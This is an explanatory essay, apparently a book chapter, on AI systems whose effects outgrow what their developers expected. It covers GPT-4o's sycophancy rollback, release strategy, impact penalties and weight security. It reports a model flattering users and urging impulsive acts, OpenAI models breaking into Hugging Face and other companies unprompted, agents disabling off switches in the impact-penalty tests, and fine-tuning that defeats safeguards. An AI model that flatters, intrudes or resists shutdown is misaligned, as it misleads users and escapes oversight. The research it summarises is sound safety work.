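In April 2025 OpenAI had a real failure that resembled the Indulging Advice Bot in several ways. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

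During part of training, OpenAI's model writes answers, software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

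The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had realised that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

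OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It later concluded that no launch is small, and acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen a year earlier. A system that people used mainly for homework and code could have become more flattering without much consequence. OpenAI's expectations were out of date partly because people's use of ChatGPT had changed while its name and appearance stayed the same.

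The beta test in Critch and Russell's story measured the right thing, but on the wrong people. OpenAI's test mostly measured whether users liked the answers, which is a poor way to detect flattery because people tend to like it. The test would probably also have missed an effect on groups of friends. If 1% of users get a new version, someone with ten friends on ChatGPT has only about a one in ten chance that even one of them has it too.

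There are no public figures on what people did because of the update. It lasted only a few days, and a decision to quit a job or end a relationship can take much longer. OpenAI could also withdraw it from everyone at once, which the Indulging Advice Bot's developers couldn't have done with copies that ran offline.

### What AI advice does to people

The best evidence on flattering advice comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 11 leading models thousands of descriptions of things people had done or were considering. On average, the models approved of these actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong,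 but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, so a developer that relies on users' ratings has little incentive to fix the problem.

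In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. This made no significant difference to how strongly flattery affected them, so labelling advice as AI-generated is unlikely to help much.

These effects could grow when both sides of a dispute take advice from a chatbot. Suppose two people who have quarrelled would each apologise with a probability of 50%, independently of the other, and flattering advice reduces that to 45%. Without advice, neither apologises in 25% of quarrels. If one of them gets the advice, the figure is 27.5%, and if both do, it is about 30%. These probabilities are invented, but in this example a study of one user at a time would miss about half of the increase.

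The experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured judgements and stated intentions, and people don't always do what they intend. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested behaviour. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's nor the human's advice changed how they divided the money.

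That is a good reason to be cautious about predicting behaviour from what people say after talking to a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence that AI advice is harmless at scale. With about 150 people in each group, a comparison between groups will usually miss an effect smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation, which could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. People in the advice groups had also stated a preference beforehand, which may have made them reluctant to change it. And everyone decided alone, as in the Indulging Advice Bot's beta test, where advice to individuals also did no visible harm.

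Regular use may also change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked participants whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues, then instructed them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The study found that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. A developer who predicts demand by asking people what they want before they have used a product could therefore be wrong, even if people answer honestly.

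### Better stories that are more alike

Some effects on ideas and writing also can't be seen in one person's work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, while others could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one idea or up to five. Readers who didn't know which stories had involved AI rated those by writers with access to its ideas as more creative and better written, and the least creative writers benefited most. But the stories with AI ideas were more similar to each other.

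Each writer had good reason to use the AI, and a test that asked readers about one story at a time would have found only benefits. The researchers found the loss of variety by comparing the stories with one another. As in the Central Park example, a suggestion that is good for each person can be worse when everyone receives it. The experiment used one model and very short stories, so the effect could be smaller when people use different models or spend longer developing an idea.

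The narrowing can also favour one group's habits over another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals. When an AI model suggested how to continue their sentences, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. An Indian writer may still be glad of the help because it saves time, and a developer who checks only whether people finish faster would record an improvement for both groups.

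### From advice to resignations

Several parts of the Indulging Advice Bot story now have real counterparts. Nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI for relationship advice, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite, although asking once is very different from relying on one bot regularly. GPT-4o's replies encouraged people to act impulsively, and OpenAI's early tests did not detect this. Flattering advice also changes what people say they intend to do. Centola's experiment supports the idea that encouragement from several contacts makes people more likely to adopt something.

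There is much less evidence that friends who receive the same AI advice would influence one another enough to cause a disaster. None of these experiments tested how a group of friends acts together after receiving the same AI advice. No one has traced a wave of resignations or college withdrawals to a chatbot, and the result of the donation experiment gives reason to doubt that advice alone would cause one.

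Quitting seems to spread among colleagues even without AI. In *Turnover Contagion* (2009), Will Felps and colleagues studied 45 branches of a bank and 1,038 departments of a hospitality company. Employees were more likely to leave if their co-workers were looking for other jobs or felt little attachment to their own, even after accounting for other differences between the employees. Employees and their co-workers may partly have been reacting to the same bad manager, but a threshold model would predict this pattern.

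A smaller version of the effect could also be hard to notice, although mass resignations on the scale of the story would be obvious in the unemployment figures. Roughly three million Americans quit their jobs every month. If a chatbot persuaded 30,000 more people across thousands of workplaces to do so, the total would rise by 1%, which is within its ordinary fluctuations. Few of those people would tell their employers that the idea had come from a chatbot.

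## Could the developers have known, and should they have held back?

If developers can't predict how many people will use a system, and might not notice the harm it does, they have a reason to release it slowly. The argument for caution goes like this:

1. Nobody can reliably forecast how many people will use an AI system, or for what.
2. Some releases cannot be undone.
3. Harm grows with use.
4. Developers should therefore limit a release until they know its effects.

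The conclusion follows from the three premises only if the downsides of waiting are smaller than the harm it prevents, and much of the political dispute is about whether they are.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

Forecasts can be too gloomy as well as too optimistic. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and mass-produce abusive posts. OpenAI released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

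Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no clear sharing of malicious code. OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. Researchers at Cornell University tested how believable the model's fake news was, using the most readable samples. People found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time. Both larger versions scored around 75%, about the same as real New York Times articles. Most of the gain in credibility therefore came with the version released in August, so withholding the last version for three more months probably achieved little.

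By November OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse", but that doesn't prove the alarm was false. OpenAI couldn't observe skilled criminals or governments well, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It also wrote its report as it released the full model, so most of its evidence concerned weaker versions. And if the delay had prevented misuse, OpenAI would also have found little of it. Still, GPT-2 never became known for a large disinformation campaign, so OpenAI probably overestimated the danger. The forms of abuse it identified were real, since spammers and scammers later used ChatGPT, but GPT-2 was too weak for them.

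Less than four years later, OpenAI made the opposite mistake with ChatGPT and badly underestimated how many people would use it. The two cases support the premise that forecasts are unreliable, but that alone doesn't justify caution, because a developer might just as well be too worried. The case for caution depends on which mistakes a developer can correct. OpenAI corrected its excessive worry about GPT-2 by publishing the full model, but if it had been too confident, it could not have recalled the weights.

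### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to any new technology. Early on, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this, so he advised choosing options that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong.

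AI products face this dilemma to different degrees. A developer that releases open weights loses control of them on the day of release. A hosted service stays under its developer's control, which is the best objection to applying the second premise to AI in general. OpenAI, for example, took about a day to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. But a hosted service can become harder to change as people come to rely on it. Many users reacted badly when OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5, although the company was technically free to switch.

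The dilemma also creates a problem for the argument's conclusion, because if some effects appear only when many people use a system, a developer that waits until it knows them will never release it. Staged release, giving access in steps and watching the effects, is a partial answer, but each step has to change the thing whose effects are uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions, and anyone could download each one from its first day. This could show whether a stronger model was more dangerous, but not what would happen as the number of users grew. To learn that about ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to admit people gradually.

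*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model. It suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that the developer can't pick only friendly testers. A leak can also end a staged release early. Stability AI at first offered Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

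Governments have also begun to ask for staged releases. Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reports that in 2026 OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", because the US government wanted time to assess what it could do, and launched it publicly on 9 July. The limits on customers' access did not apply to OpenAI's own tests, in which the same model helped break into Hugging Face in July.

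### When any one of twenty groups can release

A developer may argue that holding back is pointless because somebody else will release something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe object to that reasoning, and there is also a mathematical reason to worry when many groups decide separately whether to release.

Suppose 20 groups could each release the same harmful model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it should. The probability that at least one does so is:

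1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

When more groups are able to release a system, it is more likely that at least one will release it by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when no group is selfish or reckless. In the paper's model, every group wants what is best for everyone, and the groups' estimates of a release's value are right on average. But the most optimistic group determines what happens, and its estimate is likely to be too high.

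They assume that each group's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, each group has about a 16% chance of thinking the release is beneficial. With four groups, there is then about a 50% chance of a mistaken release. The 5% in the example above is for a more clearly harmful release, about 1.6 standard deviations below zero.

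The 64% figure also depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. If all 20 relied on one safety assessment and always reached the same conclusion, the probability would be only 5%. If they formed four independent blocs whose members always agreed, it would be about 19%. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so the real figure is probably below 64%. But asking a colleague is less likely to reveal a mistake that everyone shares.

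GPT-2 shows how restraint can fail. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published one while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, partly to show that copying it was feasible. They thought partial secrecy was futile, so they were deliberately disagreeing with OpenAI rather than making a random error. The result was still what the mathematics would predict, because everyone else's restraint couldn't stop one group from going ahead.

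Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which groups that could each release a system become less willing to act alone. One way to apply it is for each group to consider the case where all the others have declined, because only then does its own release make a difference. The others may have declined because they noticed something it missed.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models what happens if every group reasons like this. In its example, 15 groups each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and they consider a mistaken release as bad as a missed opportunity. A group with a favourable impression should go ahead only about 15% of the time. This reduces the chance that somebody releases a harmful model from 99% to about 43%, but the groups would fail to release a beneficial one about 18% of the time. If they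 took a majority vote instead, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Groups therefore do far better by consulting one another than by holding back independently, provided they know about one another and can talk.

Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem. If a beneficial release needed approval from 20 bodies, and each independently made the mistake of refusing 5% of the time, at least one would block it 64% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss this problem, citing vetoes in the UN Security Council. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* says they concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The unilateralist's curse is a good reason to consult others before an irreversible release, but not to give every competitor or official a veto.

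### Harm compared with what

Benefits grow with use, but some harms grow faster than the number of users, so a product that does more good than harm at first can do more harm than good once it is widely used. Suppose each user gains $10, while the total harm in dollars is one millionth of the square of the number of users. A thousand users would gain $10,000 in total and suffer $1 of harm, so a test of that size would make the product look excellent. At ten million users, both totals would be $100 million, and beyond that point the harm would exceed the benefit. These figures are invented, but overcrowding and imitation could produce such a pattern.

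Other harms grow more slowly than use, because the people most likely to cause them already have the means. The effect of a release therefore depends on what it adds to what people can already do. Popularity can also attract people who help fix the software, as it did for OpenClaw.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this addition marginal risk. They propose assessing one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps:

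1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how great the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven studies of open models' dangers and found six of the assessments incomplete. Those six studies couldn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though their findings weren't necessarily wrong. For example, researchers might find that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses without checking whether a web search would give the same.

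Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images. Image editors had existed for decades, but people could now fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share that model with unskilled users. Such models could run on a phone or laptop, so restricting them was no longer realistic, though platforms could still remove versions made for this purpose.

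The judgement about software flaws was made in February 2024 on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI's models have since broken into companies without being told to, and open models follow closed ones within months, so the six-step assessment needs repeating and could give a different answer today.

Assessing marginal risk can also miss large effects that build up gradually, because small increases can accumulate when each release is compared only with the one before. Twenty releases that each increased a risk by 5% would together multiply it by about 2.7, though each one might look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water, and concludes that companies or regulators must first set a level of risk they will tolerate.

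Comparing only the models' answers, as OpenAI did before launching ChatGPT, can also understate the risk. An assessment of marginal risk has to include the additional users a release will bring, and developers find these hard to predict. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't account for risks nobody has thought of.

### When publication helps defenders

Publishing a weakness can help people fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether this helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can spread.

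Software flaws often meet all three conditions. A programmer can write a patch in weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of computers. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building with ones that had no master key.

Many abuses of AI exploit social habits, which may be even harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that can't be patched. Software might detect fake voices, but checking every call would require surveillance and would sometimes flag real ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and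 does so more often than publishing software flaws. Their analysis leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so they don't claim that researchers should keep all such work secret.

Their account also covers harm that nobody intends. In such cases the fault is often in the technology itself, so researchers may be able to fix it before they publish. If a text generator tends to produce racist sentences, for example, a delay gives them time to correct it and can end once they have. But there may be nothing to fix in a system whose only danger is that criminals might want it.

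### What holding back costs

The open letter of July 2026 is the most prominent recent case against restricting open models. It followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. According to Fortune (2026), 25 companies had signed when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it on 24 July. PPC Land counted 77 organisations within three days, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the full text. Willison notes that OpenAI signed late.

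The signatories also argue that restricting open models would deprive people of benefits unrelated to defence against hackers. A hospital or small company can adapt an open model to its own work, keep its data in-house and avoid paying for the most advanced model when a cheaper one would do. Kapoor and colleagues add that scientists need stable access to a particular model to repeat an experiment, and that the safeguards on closed models can make some research impossible, such as simulating how people really talk online.

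The other argument is that restriction would concentrate power. If a few companies control the best models, a failure at any one of them affects everyone who depends on it. Those companies also decide what the models may do and say, whereas people who disagree with an open model's rules can change them. According to the Center for AI Safety, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta signed the letter, has called it dangerous to think that extreme concentration of power is the only safe path. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Amodei uses fear of AI to obtain rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than its competitors can.

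Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei denied wanting to shield his business. In a post for Anthropic, he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and agreed that open weights strengthen competition for some uses. He also argued that barring American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities. His position answers the charge that he wants to ban open models but not Sacks's charge, because tests cost money and Anthropic already has staff to run them, though the exemptions reduce that problem.

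Amodei's main counterexample on defence is biology. A capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The Center for AI Safety makes the same point and thinks attackers generally have the advantage. The signatories rely heavily on a comparison with the success of open source software, which Shevlane and Dafoe had warned AI researchers not to take for granted. The comparison is reasonable for flaws in computer code, as Hugging Face's use of an open model after its break-in suggests, but it is weak for pandemics. A single rule for every open model would therefore be too strict for some abilities or too lax for others.

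It is also uncertain how much open models spread power. The *International AI Safety Report* describes their effect on competition and market concentration as a key gap in the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to increase competition among companies that build applications, but not among chip suppliers, where the market is already highly concentrated.

Developers can't measure these costs and benefits precisely, but a rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Waiting is worthwhile if:

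p × d × H > B × m

- p is the probability that an immediate release would cause a major harm, and H is the size of that harm.
- d is the share of cases in which the delay would let someone discover and prevent it.
- B is the benefit people lose in each month of delay, and m is the number of months.

Suppose a release has a 1% risk of causing $10 billion in harm, and delaying it would prevent the harm in half of such cases. Waiting then saves $50 million on average. If people lose benefits worth $5 million a month, a nine-month delay costs $45 million, slightly less than it saves. If the delay would prevent the harm in only one case in ten, it saves $10 million, much less than it costs. The argument for caution is therefore strongest when the developer can say what it expects to learn by waiting, as OpenAI could for GPT-2, at least until the Cornell results came in. A developer that delays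 only because it feels uneasy may deprive people of a useful tool without preventing any harm.

### What developers could have known

After a harm becomes public, people tend to think it had been obvious. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had ended considered that outcome more likely than people who didn't know. This is another reason to judge developers by the records they kept before the release.

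OpenAI knew that Whisper sometimes invented text and advised against using it for high-risk decisions. A developer that foresees a danger is responsible for how it responds. Releasing the system may still be right if the benefits are large, but the developer should explain its reasons and warn users. It can't excuse itself by saying it was surprised. An accurate warning shifts some responsibility to companies that ignore it, though how much is unclear. Kapoor and colleagues note that no settled norms exist for dividing responsibility between the developer and the user of an open model. They want developers to state which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to others.

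The best evidence that a careful developer could have predicted an effect is that somebody else did, using information the developer also had. The Midas Project warned about Grok's picture editing months before people used it to make large numbers of sexualised images. Meta could have worked out that sending LLaMA's weights to many applicants made a leak likely. A developer who could have predicted the harm but didn't check is to blame, and more so if checking was easy and the possible harm was large. A hobbyist with no money can reasonably do less than a company with thousands of employees, but can still read an emailed warning.

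Bostrom and colleagues mention a much older example. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin couldn't have known how far they would spread, but he had every reason to know that rabbits breed quickly.

Nobody could have predicted some details, such as which Music Lab world would favour "Lockdown" or the exact day ChatGPT would reach a million users. Developers don't deserve blame for failing to predict such things, nor do the Berkeley researchers for failing to foresee DeepNude.

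A developer can often foresee a type of event without knowing when it will happen. OpenAI's staff couldn't tell whether ChatGPT would become popular, but they knew that some free internet products attract millions of people in days. They could have decided in advance what to do if ChatGPT did.

Luck makes blame harder to assign. Suppose two programmers release equally careless programs, and strangers happen to copy only one of them a million times. In *Moral Luck* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed why people judge such cases differently although the choices were the same. It is reasonable to criticise both programmers equally for the risk they took, since neither controlled who copied their program. But the programmer whose program spread should do more to repair the damage, because only that programmer has victims to help.

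## Ways to keep impact within what was expected

Developers can prepare for a release becoming much bigger than planned by building limits into the system or keeping the power to impose them later. Most such measures address only one or two routes to unexpected scale. Better security for a model's weights, for example, makes no difference if millions of people want to use the product.

### Penalising side effects

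Critch and Russell want AI systems to predict whether an action will have a high impact, and to avoid having more impact than their developers intended. The Indulging Advice Bot, for instance, might treat the unemployment rate as something it must not affect. It could forecast its effect on the rate using its own model of the world, or learn from a measurement from a trusted outside source.

But nobody can list everything a system should leave alone. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a way round this called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It applies to agents that learn by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The agent pays a penalty for changing how well it could achieve other goals, even ones picked at random. Breaking a factory machine would make many goals harder to achieve, so it is expensive under almost any selection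 of them. The agent's new reward is:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

- R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on another goal, number i, if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Rewards further in the future count for less.
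- ∅ means doing nothing, so each term in the penalty compares acting with not acting.
- Σ means adding up over all the extra goals.
- λ sets how much the penalty matters.

Suppose a robot has two extra goals and could earn 10 on each if it did nothing. Knocking over a vase on its way across the room would reduce these to 6 and 9, so the penalty is 4 + 1 = 5. Dividing this by the scale of 20 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a loss of about 0.17 in reward. The robot will go round the vase unless the short cut is worth more than that.

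The formula also penalises an agent for becoming more able to achieve its goals. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, because doing so lets it go on pursuing every goal.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five tiny grid worlds, using 30 random goals. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, undoing its own good work to reduce the penalty, and interfering with a process already under way. An agent that planned ahead with AUP passed all five tests. An ordinary agent failed three, and relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises making situations unreachable, failed two. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass with their design choices, so the results support those choices more than the use of random goals.

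A year later, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a much larger game where patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells that its reward ignored, and compared this agent with one trained without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
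|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Creating cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Creating cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for a penalty based on a single, automatically generated extra goal. But the researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and the benefit varied widely between tasks. When λ was too large, the agent stopped moving. The researchers also warned that an agent may affect distant parts of the world in ways the penalty doesn't measure, which is a serious gap if the concern is effects on a whole society.

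Limiting impact is even harder in real systems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that existing impact measures require observing the state of the environment, which an advanced agent on the open internet can't fully do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that an assistant can help its user while leaving bystanders with less influence over what happens, and that measures based on outcomes may miss this.

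A simpler penalty has now had some success with language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one another, some of which harmed a team that wasn't present. Penalising harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. But the researchers had told the system which harm to avoid, which a developer can't do when an effect is unexpected.

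### Why a small penalty is no protection against a million copies

Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP) compares what one agent does with what would happen if that agent did nothing. Suppose an action reduces the value of the agent's other goals by one part in ten million. With the penalty weight λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.000000067 of reward, so it will act if pleasing its user earns it 0.01. If a million copies do the same and their effects add up, they reduce the value of those goals by 10%, even though no copy has broken its limit. Each copy also measures its effect from a starting point that includes the damage other copies have already done.

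Multiplying λ by the number of copies would make each copy act as if it were choosing for all of them. In this example, the loss would rise to 0.067 and every copy would refuse. That may be too cautious, since the first few thousand copies could have acted harmlessly. The method also works only if each copy knows how many others there are.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) recognises that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, and describes how to use this deliberately. In its example, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid, and each considers only the case where the other is switched off. With only one coordinate the laser would miss, so each AI judges its own impact to be low, but together they deflect the asteroid.

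To remedy unwanted combined effects, they suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, which they admit is a patch. It might stop copies from scheming together, but it wouldn't prevent an overcrowded park, because a bot that ignores the other copies has no reason to limit its own actions because of theirs.

### What a copy would need to know

Critch and Russell propose scope sensitivity as a way to keep an AI's impact within what was expected. They think each copy of the AI needs at least a rough idea of how many other copies are running, which requires some communication, perhaps through the people in charge of a beta test.

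In practice a rough total wouldn't be enough. Suppose a health bot can suggest a walk-in clinic that has room for 200 extra patients a day. Each day 10,000 local people ask it about mild symptoms, and one in ten follows its advice. If every copy recommends the clinic, 1,000 patients arrive. If each copy recommends it with a probability of 20%, about 200 do. To work out that probability, a copy needs to know the number of local conversations, the share of people who follow the advice and the clinic's capacity. The copies must also make their random choices separately. If they all recommended the clinic on the same day out of every five, it would get 1,000 patients that day and none on the other four.

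A developer that runs the bot on its own servers can count the conversations, so scope sensitivity is feasible for a hosted product that becomes unexpectedly popular. An offline copy has no access to the current count, and at best has the figure from the day it was downloaded. If that figure was 1,000 conversations a day, the copy would estimate only 100 patients and always recommend the clinic, just as it would without scope sensitivity. It could instead act as though everyone in town had a copy, but then it would send almost nobody to the clinic, even if the clinic was half empty.

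Even connected copies might miscount how many are in use. Robert Morris feared that administrators would give his worm false answers, and someone could also falsify a shared count of AI systems. It is also unclear what to count. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that copies of the same weights may not form a single agent, since each may have its own memory and goals. For crowding, it makes sense to count every system that gives similar advice, including many fine-tuned versions whose makers never report to the original developer. Offline software is therefore safest when its developer limits it to advice that would do no harm if everyone followed it.

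### Guarding the weights

Protecting the weights works against leaks. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Each level describes the attackers a developer could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional criminals looking for easy targets.
3. Organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies.
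5. Those agencies' top-priority operations.

The report also identified 38 methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company that one of the report's authors runs. Encrypting the weights is not enough, because an attacker might bribe an employee or take over a machine that is using them.

Leading companies don't publish their level, so outsiders have to guess. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker put most of them between levels 2 and 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article from 2026, puts them at about level 3. Neither estimate comes from an audit. Level 5 is still largely a plan. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

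Strong protection of a model's weights file doesn't stop other forms of unauthorised access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported incident in April 2026, in which a group of users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began a limited release of the model. As described, the users could run Mythos but didn't obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still end their access. Meta couldn't do this with LLaMA after it had sent the weights to approved researchers.

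Competitors can also learn how a developer built its model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can reveal some of it. Secrecy also becomes less of an advantage as open models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable in hacking ability to a closed Anthropic model released five months earlier. In tests during 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

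### Testing groups and admitting people gradually

To test how peer influence changes an advice bot's effects, a developer could recruit whole groups of friends instead of separate individuals and divide the groups into three sets. Nobody gets the bot in the first set, one member of each group gets it in the second, and everyone gets it in the third. If users in the third set leave their jobs more often than users in the second, their friends' use of the bot is probably responsible.

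Economists already run experiments like this. In a study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues offered job-search help to young people in 235 areas of France, and varied the share of eligible jobseekers who received the offer from area to area. People who got help were more likely to find stable work at first, but part of this gain came from taking jobs that other jobseekers nearby would have got. If the researchers had only compared people within one town, they would have counted the whole gain as a benefit.

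Group tests need more participants because friends resemble each other. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2 between members, 1,000 testers give about as much information as 556 unrelated ones. Group tests also reveal only what happens within a group, such as whether friends encourage each other to resign. They would not show whether a million users would overwhelm a clinic. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends asking how far a failure could spread and whether it could set off others. Its example is a set of similar financial agents that all make the same mistaken trades. A developer could test for this by running thousands of copies together in a simulated market.

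Admitting users in stages can catch problems that are too rare to show up in a small test. If a serious harm has not occurred among 10,000 typical users, the developer can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to 30,000 cases among 100 million people. After a million users without a case, the limit falls to 300 cases. At each stage, somebody has to look for harm, and the developer has to wait long enough for it to appear.

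A developer can admit users gradually only if the product is hosted. Even then, a staged release offers limited protection against repurposing, because early users may be too few or too well behaved to discover the use that later becomes a problem.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Once people can copy a model's weights, the developer's best hope is that the model resists harmful changes. One way to build in this resistance is to simulate harmful fine-tuning repeatedly during training and adjust the weights so that it would achieve little. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) did this, and their safeguards held through thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that modest changes to the attacker's training set-up could defeat such defences, so the first tests had made them look stronger than they were.

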